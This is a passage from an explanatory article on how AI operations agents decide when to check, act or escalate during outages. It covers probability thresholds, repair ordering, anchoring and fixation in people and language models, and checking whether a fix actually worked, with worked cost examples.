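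*T* + *p*(1 − *Se*)*B* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*)*C*

Escalating costs *pB*, and acting costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Setting the cost of checking equal to each of these gives the two thresholds:

testing threshold = ((1 − *Sp*)*C* + *T*) / ((1 − *Sp*)*C* + *Se* × *B*)

test-treatment threshold = (*Sp* × *C* − *T*) / (*Sp* × *C* + (1 − *Se*)*B*)

For the three-minute check, they are:

| Fix | Call the engineer if *p* is | Check if *p* is | Act if *p* is |
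|---|---|---|---|
| Revert | below 0.09 | never | above 0.09 |
| Failover | below 0.38 | 0.38–0.91 | above 0.91 |
| Rebuild | below 0.93 | 0.93–0.997 | above 0.997 |

*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains another way to derive the two thresholds, from the single action threshold and the accuracy of the test. The failover's threshold of 0.75 equals odds of 3 to 1. A check that is 90% accurate multiplies or divides the odds by nine, so it can change the decision if the odds start between 1 to 3 and 27 to 1, or 25% to 96%. Because the delay costs $3,000, the check is worth running only between 38% and 91%.

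These formulas assume a yes-or-no result of fixed accuracy. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* points out that many tests return a number, and that the best cut-off for a positive result depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. It shows that ignoring this leads to too little testing. A check that measures how much slower the database runs under the new setting also returns a number, so an agent that was already fairly sure could accept a small slowdown as confirmation, while a doubtful one should require a large slowdown.

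### Using a cheap fix as the test

In the checkout outage, the revert is the best test of the diagnosis. It costs $800 on average, compared with $3,000 for the check, and it ends the outage if the diagnosis is right. If the revert fails, that cause is ruled out, so an agent considering a failover should try the revert first.

*Before Agents Decide* (2026) distinguishes actions that make progress from actions that produce evidence. With a puzzle cube, for example, turning one face may bring the solver closer to a solution, while rotating the whole cube only reveals another side. A revert both makes progress and produces evidence. Breese and Heckerman (1996), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, likewise treat a repair or configuration change as a source of information about where the fault is.

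A fix can change the evidence needed for further diagnosis. The method in *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty* (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1994) discards every earlier observation that a repair could have changed. Suppose the agent counts 5,000 open database connections and then restarts the payment program, which closes them all. The old count no longer describes the system, so if the checkout is still failing, the agent has to wait for connections to build up again before a new count is useful.

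A fix is also a poor test if it changes two things at once. If a revert requires a database restart and the checkout recovers, either the old setting or the restart could be responsible. The engineers might then reverse a harmless change and leave the real fault in place. A short check beforehand is worth more when the fix would obscure the cause like this, but it may still not be worth the delay.

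### Which repair to try first

An agent may have several possible repairs and no good check to choose between them. In *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (1995), Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse stress that the aim is usually to get the device working, not just to diagnose the fault, so they look for the sequence of checks and repairs with the lowest expected cost. Comparing every sequence quickly becomes impractical, since five components and three possible observations already give nearly 340,000 outcomes.

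There is a much simpler rule. The agent should try repairs in descending order of:

probability that the repair works / cost of the repair

This order is optimal under three assumptions:

- Exactly one component is faulty.
- The cost of each repair does not depend on what has been tried before.
- Between repairs, the agent observes only whether the system is working.

Suppose the checkout problem has only two possible causes, the configuration change (60% likely) and a memory fault in the payment program (40% likely). A revert takes two minutes and costs $2,000, whether or not it works. A restart takes one minute and costs $1,000.

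| Repair | Probability | Cost | Probability per $1,000 | Average total if tried first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revert | 60% | $2,000 | 0.30 | $2,000 + 40% × $1,000 = $2,400 |
| Restart | 40% | $1,000 | 0.40 | $1,000 + 60% × $2,000 = $2,200 |

The agent should try the restart first, although it is less likely to work. Choosing by the ratio is right if the agent can try both fixes. If there is time for only one, the agent should choose the fix that saves the most compared with escalating, which is the revert.

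Heckerman and colleagues treat a call to an expert as a repair that always works. Calling the engineer costs $20,000, so its probability of success divided by its cost is 0.05 per $1,000. Both repairs have higher ratios, so the agent should try them before it calls. If each repair cost $20,000, the agent should call first.

The assumptions often fail in outages. More than half of the tasks in Incident-Arena contain several faults, and a mistaken failover can raise the cost of every later repair. Heckerman and colleagues partly address these problems by recalculating the probabilities and costs after each step. They also allow checks between repairs. To decide whether to run one, they compare the expected cost with and without one more check, then repeat the comparison.

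An agent that considers only the next check can miss a pair of checks that would be worth making. Suppose the agent is 20% sure of its diagnosis and has two independent 30-second checks, each 90% accurate. One confirmation would raise *p* to 69%, which isn't enough to justify a failover, so the agent would skip both checks and call the engineer, at an average cost of $4,000. But two confirmations would raise *p* to 95%, which is enough. Making the first check, and the second only if the first confirms the diagnosis, would reduce the average cost to about $1,900.

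### Evidence that arrives minute by minute

Some evidence comes as a series of weak readings, and the agent has to decide when it has seen enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) traces the standard method, sequential analysis, to Abraham Wald's work on quality control. The agent reconsiders after each reading, instead of fixing the number of readings in advance, and stops when the evidence is strong enough for or against the diagnosis.

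After each reading, the agent updates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the readings so far would be if the diagnosis were true than if it were false. Wald's test stops at two boundaries:

- Accept the diagnosis when the ratio reaches (1 − *β*)/*α*.
- Reject it when the ratio falls to *β*/(1 − *α*).

Here *α* is the tolerated chance of accepting a false diagnosis, and *β* is the tolerated chance of rejecting a true one. The formulas are approximate because the last reading usually moves the ratio past the boundary. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) uses the logarithm of the ratio, so each new piece of evidence is added to the total.

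Suppose the agent examines a sample of failed payments every minute. The sample points to the configuration change 70% of the time if that is the cause and 30% of the time if it is not. Each supporting reading multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each contrary reading divides them by 7/3. If the agent calls the engineer only after giving up on the diagnosis, the cheapest rule for the failover is:

- Fail over when supporting readings lead by three, which raises *p* from 60% to 95%.
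- Call the engineer when contrary readings lead by two, which lowers *p* to 22%.

This takes about five minutes on average and costs about $8,500, including the delay and mistakes, compared with $12,000 for calling a human immediately. The two boundaries correspond to an *α* of about 7% and a *β* of about 17%.

The calculation assumes that each reading is new evidence. Ten consecutive readings from one faulty sensor provide little more evidence than one reading, so an agent that counts them separately will soon be far too confident.

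Time can also run out before the evidence reaches either boundary. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026), which describes an agent that diagnoses problems by asking questions, warns that reaching the question limit does not make a diagnosis certain. If the engineer is about to arrive, the agent should report its current probability. It shouldn't start a check it can't finish in time. In fault-diagnosis tests in *Late but Valuable* (2026), an agent whose inspection overran the deadline had to use a default action and still paid for the inspection.

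### When the price of waiting changes

So far, every minute of checking has cost $1,000. In a real outage, the price may change while the check is running.

When a queue grows during a check, the harm lasts longer than the check. If 100 orders arrive each minute and the shop can process 150, a three-minute check adds 300 orders to the backlog. These take six minutes to clear after the checkout recovers.

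The cost of delay can jump when a cache expires. Suppose stored copies of the shop's pages limit losses to $200 a minute, but losses rise to $1,000 a minute once the copies expire. A three-minute check costs $600 if the copies last throughout and $1,400 if they expire after two minutes. The agent should do its slower checks before the cache expires.

The fix itself can become more dangerous as peak load approaches. If a mistaken failover would cost $120,000 by the time the check ends, the average cost of checking first rises from $6,600 to $9,000. That is still cheaper than calling the engineer without a check, but if a mistaken failover would cost $195,000, checking first is no longer cheaper.

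The wait for a person's fix is also uncertain. *Diviner* (2026), an analysis of several thousand incidents in recommendation and ranking systems, finds that median mitigation time varied more than tenfold both across and within categories of cause. A company that assumes the same wait for every incident will misjudge the value of many checks.

### Calling the engineer before starting the check

The $6,600 figure assumes the agent calls the engineer only after the check, so the check adds three minutes to every outage. If it calls first and checks while the engineer is on the way, the engineer's fix comes 20 minutes after the start either way.

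The check then adds to the cost only in the 54 of the 100 outages where it leads to a fix that works. Its average cost falls from $3,000 to $1,620, and the total cost falls to $5,220. The longest check worth running increases from about 8 minutes to about 15.

In those 54 outages, though, the engineer was called unnecessarily. At $150 per call, this costs an average of $81 per outage, far less than the $1,380 saved. Calling first is worthwhile here unless a call costs more than about $2,560. But in a minor incident that loses $10 a minute, an early call would save only about $14, so the agent should finish the check before calling anyone.

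An early call is more valuable when engineers are busy. *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* counts the time spent queueing for an expert as part of the cost of a visit. If the engineer can't start for another ten minutes, the agent can use that time to investigate, but only if it has already joined the queue.

### Agents that investigate too long

Language models often keep checking after their checks have become useless. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents a search tool for answering questions and made the tool return irrelevant text. The agents recognized 97–100% of these results as useless, but most kept searching. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row, and it stopped to answer only one of them. When forced to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

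Telling the agents about the limit didn't solve the problem. The smaller models waited until their last permitted action, and when the researchers doubled the limit, they searched the broken tool about twice as many times without succeeding more often. Writing the stopping rule into the prompt worked only partly. The rule worked for every model when the surrounding program enforced it. After five useless results in a row, the program allowed the agent only to answer. Clark and colleagues found that in a different task, outage diagnosis, agents can also stop too early, at the first plausible anomaly.

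Longer investigations also bring small gains in diagnosis. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 recorded failures. One setup using GPT-6.1 Sol named the right component first in 85.6% of cases and took 45 seconds per case. The most accurate setup reached 88.9% but took 277 seconds. In the checkout outage, the extra time would cost almost $3,900, while raising *p* by three percentage points would reduce the average cost of a failover by only about $2,000. The two setups' accuracy differed by only three cases, so the gain could also be chance.

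An agent's choice of what to check may matter more than how long it investigates. Lu, Fang and colleagues analyzed 5,000 investigations in *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) and found that when investigations failed, the agents had drifted toward unrelated services or repeated shallow queries. In one failed investigation, the agent reached the faulty service but never inspected its metrics, then rechecked the symptom and blamed the wrong service.

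Developers can train a model to stop checking at the right time or use a program to decide. *CaRT* (2025) trains the model, and notes that models trained under strict length limits adapt poorly to unfamiliar tasks. *RetinaGuard* (2026), a system that screens images of the eye for disease, uses a program. It runs another tool only if the expected value of the information exceeds the tool's measured running time multiplied by a fixed penalty per millisecond. An operations agent could use the same rule with the current loss rate as the penalty, if the team has measured how long each check takes and how often its result is right.

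## Keeping other explanations open after the first hypothesis

Another check is useful only if its result can change the agent's diagnosis. People who diagnose failures under pressure often stick with their first explanation even after seeing evidence against it. Psychologists call this fixation, and language models do it too. It usually starts with anchoring, in which a first hypothesis influences how someone interprets later evidence.

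### Three patterns of fixation

De Keyser and Woods (1990) describe three patterns in the behavior of people who operate complex equipment:

- **"Everything but that."** The operators consider many explanations but never the right one. They jump from one action to the next without success.
- **"This and nothing else."** The operators hold to one explanation or strategy. They repeat the same action or recheck the same data, although nothing improves.
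- **"Everything is OK."** The operators explain away signs that something is wrong.

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor system. The operators had no gauge for the water around the core, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. That level was high, and they concluded that the system held too much water. They cut back the emergency water supply while the core was losing water.

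A high level in the tank normally meant a full system, and the operators' training had stressed the danger of overfilling it. But the pressure was falling, which didn't fit with a full system. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, which the operators put down to a small leak they already knew about. The panel light that suggested the valve had closed showed only that the controls had sent a signal to close it. Water escaped for more than two hours until a recently arrived supervisor had a backup valve closed, and about half of the core melted.

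Fixation often starts from a sensible interpretation of the early evidence. In 2025, for example, Cloudflare's engineers had good reasons to suspect an attack. Johnson and colleagues (1988) describe "garden path" problems, in which strong early clues suggest a plausible wrong answer and weaker later clues suggest the right one. A method that works on most problems fails on these. But operators should not revise their diagnosis at every contrary reading, because some are false alarms.

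### Who corrects a wrong diagnosis

Woods (1984) studied 23 experienced nuclear plant crews in 99 simulated emergencies. The crews noticed about half of their mistakes in carrying out an action, such as using the wrong control, but none of their mistakes in diagnosing the state of the plant. The person who did correct a diagnosis was often someone new to the problem, as at Three Mile Island.

Software engineers sometimes correct themselves. *Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (Allspaw, 2015) examines an outage at Etsy, an online marketplace, during the busy shopping season of 2014. Allspaw reconstructed what eight engineers were thinking from their chat messages, records of the graphs they viewed, and interviews. A 2020 blog summary of his thesis, also titled *Trade-offs under pressure*, gives the timeline.

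At 1:06 p.m., people began to report that Etsy's personalized homepage was showing everyone the same generic items. Twelve minutes later, the engineers noticed that requests for the page's sidebar had become very slow. At 1:24 they discussed whether a "featured shop" in the sidebar was responsible, and by 1:32 they had traced the errors to a single shop, which had closed. At 1:36 they found that the link to this shop came from a post on Etsy's blog, so they dropped the featured-shop theory and took down the post. Etsy's software did not cache the error message for the missing shop, so every visit to the homepage triggered a full new request.

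The team discussed five hypotheses during the outage and followed each with a search for evidence that would confirm or refute it. Allspaw identified three rules of thumb behind the diagnosis:

1. Look for a recent software change that fits the symptoms.
2. If there is none, widen the search to anything that might have contributed.
3. To choose a direction, follow the explanation that comes to mind most easily, because the symptoms match a recent event or a past one that was hard to diagnose.

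The last rule saves time, but it also makes anchoring more likely. At Etsy, a blog post triggered the outage, not a software change, so an agent that always blames the latest release would have missed it. The study covers only one outage, so it can't show how often engineers recover from a wrong theory. The team also had an advantage over a lone agent, because its members knew different parts of the system and generally sought each other's agreement before changing anything.

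### Anchoring in 48,000 simulated failures

Researchers at the University of Waterloo looked for similar mistakes in language models in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026). They took 300 recorded failures from two applications, converted the telemetry into alerts, and gave each model a map of how the system's parts depended on each other. The model had to give three ranked hypotheses, each naming the faulty component, the type of fault and the path the failure had taken.

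The study covered six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ranging from a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to Command R+ with 104 billion. Depending on the run, the model answered in one pass, investigated step by step with simple tools, or wrote a plan and then carried it out. Varying the setup in these and other ways produced 48,000 runs.

Even the best model, Qwen 3 32B, got both the component and the type of fault right in its first hypothesis in at most 31% of runs on the smaller application and 3.5% on the larger one.

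The researchers read samples of the models' reasoning and listed 16 reasoning failures, such as inventing evidence or getting the order of events wrong. GPT-5 then used this list to label 3,073 runs. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the labeled runs, and their agreement was high.

Four of the failures had the clearest link to wrong answers:

- anchoring on one hypothesis
- failing to update a belief after contrary evidence
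- choosing evidence arbitrarily
- repeating the same reasoning without progress

The share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower when one of these was present than when it was absent, and a correct answer was at least 45% less likely.

This association may not be causal. A difficult failure might cause a model both to anchor and to answer wrongly, so preventing the anchoring might help less than these figures suggest. The models are also well behind the leading ones of late 2026, and each test had only one fault. Newer models still fixated in the SREGym tests, but those tests didn't measure how much this reduced their accuracy.

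Longer investigations did not reliably help in the Waterloo study. Runs with several steps contained slightly more reasoning failures than single-pass runs (about five on average, compared with 4.6) and were often no more accurate. More data could also reduce accuracy, which often rose when Riddell and colleagues withheld the alerts based on traces. The models had concentrated on which programs called each other and overlooked other connections, such as which machine a program ran on.

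### How Claude misreads a lost cache

In March 2026, Palcuie told a conference in London about a mistake Claude makes repeatedly when he uses it to investigate outages at Anthropic. The servers that run Claude keep a cache of intermediate results so they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new word. If they lose this cache, they suddenly have to redo a lot of work.

On a graph, requests roughly double when errors appear, and later both fall together. Each time, Claude concludes that the extra requests caused the errors and that Anthropic needs more servers, when a lost cache actually caused both the errors and the extra requests. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times. He can add a note about this case to Claude's standing instructions, but he expects Claude to keep confusing correlation with causation in the many situations the note doesn't cover. He also warns that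 Claude's explanation immediately persuades engineers new to the team.

Claude can also notice a possibility that an engineer would have missed. On New Year's Eve, it was investigating server errors and found a bug that occurred when a request contained exactly 22 images. It then checked who was sending these requests and found about 200 accounts, all of which had started that evening. They belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period, and Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have treated the errors as an ordinary bug and would not have called in the account abuse team.

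These examples come from one engineer, so they don't give an error rate, but they suggest that the mistake depends on the pattern in the evidence. Claude found the 22-image connection by running further queries, whereas two lines rising together on a graph seemed to need no further explanation.

### Writing down several hypotheses before any query

An agent can list possible causes before it looks at any data that might favor one of them. Riddell and colleagues recommend encouraging a range of hypotheses early on but don't test whether this helps. They do require three hypotheses at the end of each run, which provides some indirect evidence. The table shows how often Qwen 3 32B named the right component when it answered in one pass.

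| | First hypothesis | Any of three hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller application, model | 36% | 52% |
| Smaller application, random guessing | 10% | 30% |
| Larger application, model | 7% | 22% |
| Larger application, random guessing | 2% | 5% |

On the smaller application, the two extra hypotheses added 16 percentage points, barely more than the 14 or so that two random guesses among the remaining components would have added. On the larger application, they added 15 points, compared with about three for random guesses. Requiring a model to offer alternatives can therefore be worthwhile, but the researchers noticed that models often "reach" for a second and third hypothesis with little evidence.

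For the checkout outage, the agent might list the configuration change at 60%, a memory fault in the payment program at 30%, and something else at 10%. It includes the last entry as a reminder that the true cause may not be one it has named.

The agent should also record why it ruled anything out. In one hospital incident, a heart surgery patient's blood pressure fell because an infusion device was delivering too much of a drug. The physicians had switched the device off, and its display showed no drug flowing, so they did not suspect it until the bag was nearly empty. They treated the low blood pressure correctly in the meantime, and the patient suffered no lasting harm. A note reading "ruled out because the display shows no flow" would have made it clearer that nobody had checked the bag.

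### Looking for evidence against the diagnosis

An agent that suspects the configuration change may search the logs for database timeouts and find many. If a memory fault would produce just as many, the timeouts are no reason to prefer either explanation, and the agent's confidence in its diagnosis should stay at 60%. If it instead doubles the odds on that diagnosis after each of three such searches, its confidence rises to 92%, past the 75% threshold for failover. It then fails over, which costs $12,000 more on average than calling the engineer.

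A better check is one whose result should differ between the explanations. If another program uses the same database, the agent can see whether that program is failing too. Suppose the chance that it is failing is 90% if the configuration change is the cause, 10% if the payment program has a memory fault, and 50% if the cause is something else. Bayes' rule gives:

| Cause | Before the check | Other program is failing | Other program is working |
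|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration change | 60% | 87% | 16% |
| Memory fault | 30% | 5% | 71% |
| Something else | 10% | 8% | 13% |

If the other program is working, the agent can move to the next explanation on its list and restart the payment program. Before running a check, it should write down which result would count against its diagnosis, so that it doesn't reinterpret the result afterwards.

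The engineers at Etsy tested their hypotheses this way, but there was no comparison group of engineers who didn't. For language models, the closest evidence is Kaddour and colleagues' test of fault-finding reviewers, which had mixed results.

### Bringing in an agent that hasn't seen the investigation

A long transcript contains many statements that support the agent's current theory, and the agent rereads them whenever it chooses its next step. A second agent can start without those statements. It should get the alerts, access to the telemetry, and a list of changes made during the outage, because those changes affect what it will see. It should get the first agent's diagnosis only after reaching its own.

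The blog post *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* argues that a single agent can never escape fixation. One agent may be enough for some incidents, but a company has to recover from all of them, so it will eventually need a team of agents, people or both. The post adds that a team has to work to keep a shared picture of what is happening. The post doesn't test these claims, and the best evidence that fresh eyes help, Woods's simulator results, is about people.

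A second agent adds little time if it works in parallel. Disagreement between the two agents can delay the response, but it is also a sign that the evidence supports more than one explanation. An engineer can also provide the fresh view if they look at the evidence before reading the agent's theory. Otherwise they may be swayed, as Palcuie's new colleagues are.

### Why copies of one model can share an error

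A fresh agent running on the same model starts without the transcript but has the same training. If the training data often linked a rise in requests and errors to a lack of capacity, every copy may make that link. Palcuie's experience suggests this, since Claude misread the same pattern in separate incidents.

Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, and the company runs three copies from scratch. Assume that copies that are wrong all name the same wrong cause. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong in only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of outages. All three would be right in 34.3%, so a unanimous diagnosis would be right 93% of the time:

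0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) = 0.93

Suppose instead that 20% of outages mislead every copy, and that in the other 80% each copy independently has a 12.5% chance of being wrong. Each copy is still right 70% of the time. But all three are now wrong in about 20% of outages and right in about 54%, so a unanimous diagnosis is right only 73% of the time.

The difference matters for the failover, which requires 75% confidence in the diagnosis. A company that assumed the copies' errors were independent would let three agreeing copies start the failover when it should call the engineer.

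Using a model from another company may help, but different companies' models can learn from similar data, and in Kaddour and colleagues' tests they often made the same wrong forecast. Giving agents different evidence may help more than using different models. For example, one agent could start from the list of recent changes, and another could start from the failed payments without seeing that list.

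### A time limit for each hypothesis

An agent can also set a deadline for confirming its leading hypothesis. The deadline is useful because a failure to find confirmation is itself evidence. Suppose that when a configuration change is the cause, the agent usually confirms it quickly, within five minutes in 80% of cases, and that it never confirms a false diagnosis. If five minutes have passed without confirmation, the probability falls from 60% to:

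(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4) = 23%

The agent should then move on to the next explanation on its list. It doesn't need to discard the first, because 23% is still above the 9% threshold for a configuration revert.

The right time limit depends on how long a true diagnosis normally takes to confirm, which a company can estimate from past incidents. A limit that is too short leads to the opposite mistake of jumping between problems without finishing work on any of them, which psychologists call thematic vagabonding. The team at Etsy worked on the featured-shop theory for 12 minutes before dropping it. That work led to the true cause, but with a two-minute limit the team might have moved on before finishing it.

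The case for time limits on hypotheses rests on this reasoning, not on trials during outages. A program should probably enforce the deadline, as with Zhang and colleagues' limit on useless searches, because instructing the model may not be enough.

### When the first guess is good enough

Research on naturalistic decision-making, which studies experienced people at work, gives a reason not to require alternatives every time. Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders and found that they rarely compared options. They recognized a type of situation, thought of an action that usually worked in it, imagined how it would play out, and went ahead if they saw no problem. Experts' first ideas are often good, and a fire can spread while a commander lists alternatives.

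First guesses can be right in software too. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes a night when about 44 automated tests had stopped running. Claude linked this to a feature someone had switched on that morning. Working through unlikely alternatives before checking the feature would only have delayed the answer.

But Klein also found that poor decisions came mainly from too little experience, too little information, or not thinking through what an action would do. An agent may have read about thousands of outages and still have little experience of the system in front of it. It also may not have learned how its earlier diagnoses turned out, and experts develop good intuition partly through that kind of feedback.

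The effort an agent spends on alternatives should depend on the fix. In the checkout outage, a configuration revert is cheap enough to try first, and the agent can consider alternatives if the checkout still fails. For a failover, a one-minute check of the other program would reduce the average cost from $12,000 to $7,000, including the cost of the delay.

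## Predicting what a fix will do and checking the result

An easy fix such as the configuration revert also tests the diagnosis, but the result is easy to misread. If the share of failed payments falls from 90% to 60%, an agent may count this as confirmation or as failure, depending on whether it already favored or doubted the diagnosis. The agent can avoid this by writing down, before it applies the fix, what measurable effect it expects, how large the effect should be, and when it should appear.

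### What to write down

For the checkout outage, the agent might record this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The configuration change damaged the primary database node |
| Fix | Restore the earlier settings at 2:10 p.m. |
| Expected effect | The share of failed payments falls from 90% to below 1% by 2:15 |
| What should stay the same | The number of customers trying to pay, and the speed of the search page, which uses another database |
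| What would count against the diagnosis | More than 1% of payments still fail at 2:15, or failures began to drop before 2:10 |

The fourth line guards against side effects and false successes. If half the customers give up and leave, the number of errors halves even though the checkout is no better.

The deadline has to allow time for the fix to work and for enough payments to go through. The agent needs about 300 payments in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. At 100 orders a minute, that takes about three minutes.

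Waiting also costs money. The earlier $2,000 cost of a mistaken revert was based on a two-minute attempt. A five-minute wait increases that cost to $5,000 and raises the action threshold from 0.09 to 0.20, still far below the agent's confidence of 0.60. If the agent calls the engineer before it reverts, most of those minutes will pass anyway.

### Strong inference

The idea of deciding in advance what would refute an explanation is much older than operations agents. Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, argued that molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing faster than other sciences because their researchers applied a simple routine to every problem:

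1. Think of several hypotheses.
2. Design an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one of them.
3. Carry it out so that the result is clear.
4. Repeat with the hypotheses that remain.

Platt argued that a theory that fits every result predicts nothing, so he recommended asking of any theory, "what experiment could disprove your hypothesis?" He tells a story, possibly apocryphal, about a chemist who explained to his class why a bond was longer in one compound than in another. When a student pointed out that the bond was shorter, the chemist explained why it was shorter just as easily.

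Platt supports his claim about speed with famous successes but doesn't compare scientists who used the method with those who didn't, so his evidence is weak. The logic of ruling out hypotheses doesn't depend on that claim. Platt also cared more about ruling out hypotheses than about precision, and warned that a rough numerical match may be no better than a rule of thumb. The 1% in the agent's prediction is useful only because most other causes would probably leave the error rate above 1%.

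*Fifty years of J. R. Platt's strong inference* notes that many students confuse a hypothesis with a prediction of how an experiment will turn out. An agent also has to distinguish the two, because errors can stop when it predicted they would even if the configuration change it blamed didn't cause them.

Google's troubleshooting chapter applies similar reasoning to computer systems. Engineers can compare the state of the system with their theories, or "treat" the system by changing it in a controlled way and observing the result. Ideally, the result rules one group of hypotheses in and another out. Suppose an application can't reach its database because either the network has failed or the database is refusing connections. A successful connection with the application's own credentials can refute the second explanation. A reply to a test signal sent to the database server may refute the first,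 but if an engineer sends the signal from a workstation, a firewall might block it and make a working network look broken.

A prediction can also refute a theory before anyone applies a fix. In one of the chapter's examples, a customer's application on Google's App Engine became almost ten times slower. A developer noticed that one kind of database query had increased at the same time, which suggested a missing index. But images and other static files, which didn't come from the database, had also become slow, so the engineers dropped the theory without building the index.

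### Updating the diagnosis after the revert

Until now, the worked outage has assumed that the revert restores service if the configuration change is the cause, and only then. A real check is less clear-cut. Suppose the prediction comes true 90% of the time if the diagnosis is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. It can fail despite a right diagnosis if, for example, the bad setting has already corrupted files. It can come true despite a wrong one if the checkout recovers by itself. In 100 such outages:

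| | Errors below 1% in five minutes | Errors still above 1% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The configuration change is the cause | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Something else is the cause | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Success raises the diagnosis probability from 60% to 54/62, or 87%. Failure lowers it to 6/38, or 16%. In general, if the prediction comes true with probability *a* when the diagnosis is right and *b* when it is wrong, success changes *p* to:

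*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If the fix works, there is still a 13% chance that the real fault is elsewhere and may return, so the agent should keep the configuration change blocked, save the evidence and continue watching the checkout. If the fix fails, the agent should not move on to the failover, which addresses the same suspected cause and needs at least 75% confidence.

A company can estimate *a* and *b* from its own records, but its estimate of *b* will be too low unless it includes reverts that seemed to work and later proved irrelevant.

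### Predictions that almost any cause would satisfy

Suppose the agent predicts only that errors will go down. Errors can also go down because they fluctuate or because customers give up, so the prediction might come true 95% of the time if the diagnosis is right and 85% if it is wrong. A correct prediction would then raise *p* only from 60% to 63%. If *a* and *b* are equal, a correct prediction doesn't change *p*.

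In the App Engine case, the customer had a launch the following week, so Google's engineers recommended moving the application to machines with more processing power. The application became acceptably fast, but more processing power would have helped with many possible causes, so the speedup didn't identify the cause. The engineers treated the faster machines as a way to get through the launch and kept looking. They found that a security scan had created thousands of access-control records, which the application then checked on every request.

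A late deadline also weakens a prediction. If a checkout with some other fault has a 20% chance of recovering in any five-minute period, it has a 59% chance of recovering within 20 minutes. Even if a correct revert works within 20 minutes 98% of the time, a recovery within that time raises *p* only to 71%.

Changing only part of the system makes the test stronger. Suppose the shop runs separate databases in two regions, and both failed after the same change. The agent reverts the change in one region and predicts that errors will fall there but not in the other. If this happens 85% of the time when the diagnosis is right and 2% of the time when it is wrong, seeing it raises *p* to 98%. But leaving half the customers without a checkout for an extra five minutes costs $2,500. That is probably too much to spend on testing a cheap revert, but it might be worthwhile before a riskier fix.

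### False signs of recovery

Some failures end without intervention, as about a fifth of serious incidents did in Microsoft's generative AI services. In SREGym, Clark and colleagues deliberately inject two disturbances every five minutes, each lasting two minutes. If an agent responds to one, the disturbance will end before a five-minute deadline whatever the agent does. Cloudflare's network repeatedly recovered and failed in November 2025 because it was receiving good and bad files in turn, so an unrelated fix made just before a good file arrived would have seemed to work. The agent should check whether errors began to fall before the fix could have taken effect, and whether the recovery lasts longer than any regular cycle in the system.

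A restart can hide a fault for a while. If a program leaks memory and takes 40 minutes to run out, restarting it will bring errors down within five minutes, and they will stay down for another half hour. Also predicting that memory use will stay level for the next ten minutes would expose the leak much sooner. Benchmarks can reward such restarts. Chen and colleagues found that in eight ITBench problems, the program that caused the fault couldn't recognize a restarted component, so the fault vanished. They note that restarting might not fix a lasting fault, such as a wrong setting or a broken disk.

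Delays cause the opposite mistake, in which a good fix looks like a failure. Suppose every payment fails before the revert and none fails afterwards, but the agent's graph shows a ten-minute average. The graph still shows 50% errors five minutes after the revert, and doesn't drop below 1% until almost ten minutes have passed. The agent should measure the error rate only for payments made since the fix.

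Other people may be changing the system at the same time. If an engineer restarts the payment program just as the agent reverts the configuration, the checkout will probably recover even if the cause was a memory fault. If three-quarters of the other possible causes are memory faults, and the restart cures 90% of those, success raises *p* only to 65%. The agent should announce its fix and, at the deadline, check the record of changes before it interprets the result.

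An alert can clear while customers are still having problems. In one test of Stratus, a service was running the wrong program file. Every component looked healthy, yet 115 of 117 simulated requests failed. Stratus kept investigating, replaced the file, and then saw no failures in 120 requests. At the shop, the best measure of success is therefore whether payments complete, including some test purchases, rather than whether the original alert clears.

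### When the prediction fails

If more than 1% of payments are still failing at the deadline, the agent should undo the fix, lower the probability it gives the diagnosis and choose its next step from the updated list of causes. It should not add a second fix on top of the first, because it couldn't tell which one had helped or done harm, and the first might stop the second from working.

The evidence that undoing a failed fix helps is mixed. Undo greatly improved Stratus's results in AIOpsLab, but in ITBench, Stratus solved nine of 18 problems with or without it. Chen and colleagues explain that restarts were enough for eight of those problems, and that many of the agent's other mistakes, such as naming a program image that didn't exist, were easy to notice and correct on the next try. They warn that without undo, less visible damage could still build up.

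A stated prediction is stricter than Stratus's no-regression rule. A fix that does nothing passes that rule but fails the prediction.

Undoing a fix can also cause harm. After the failed revert, there is still a 16% chance that the new settings damaged the database, and restoring those settings could do more damage. If the agent has confirmed that the old settings are safe with the current data, it may be better to leave them in place. It should then record them as part of the new starting point, so that nobody later mistakes them for the original state.

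The agent needs a separate rule for partial recovery. If errors fall from 90% to 30% and stay there, the agent may have repaired one of two faults, in which case undoing the fix would bring that fault back. Before reverting, the agent should decide how large an improvement would justify keeping the fix, then make a new prediction for the errors that remain.

If there is no improvement, the updated probabilities point to the next fix:

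| Cause | Before the revert | After the revert fails | After a restart also fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration change | 60% | 16% | 35% |
| Memory fault | 30% | 63% | 18% |
| Something else | 10% | 21% | 47% |

These figures assume that predictions about the restart are as reliable as those about the revert. If the agent called the engineer at the start, a correct restart after five minutes would save $15,000 and a mistaken one would cost $3,000. Restarting is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a memory fault is above 17%, and here it is 63%.

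### How many fixes to try

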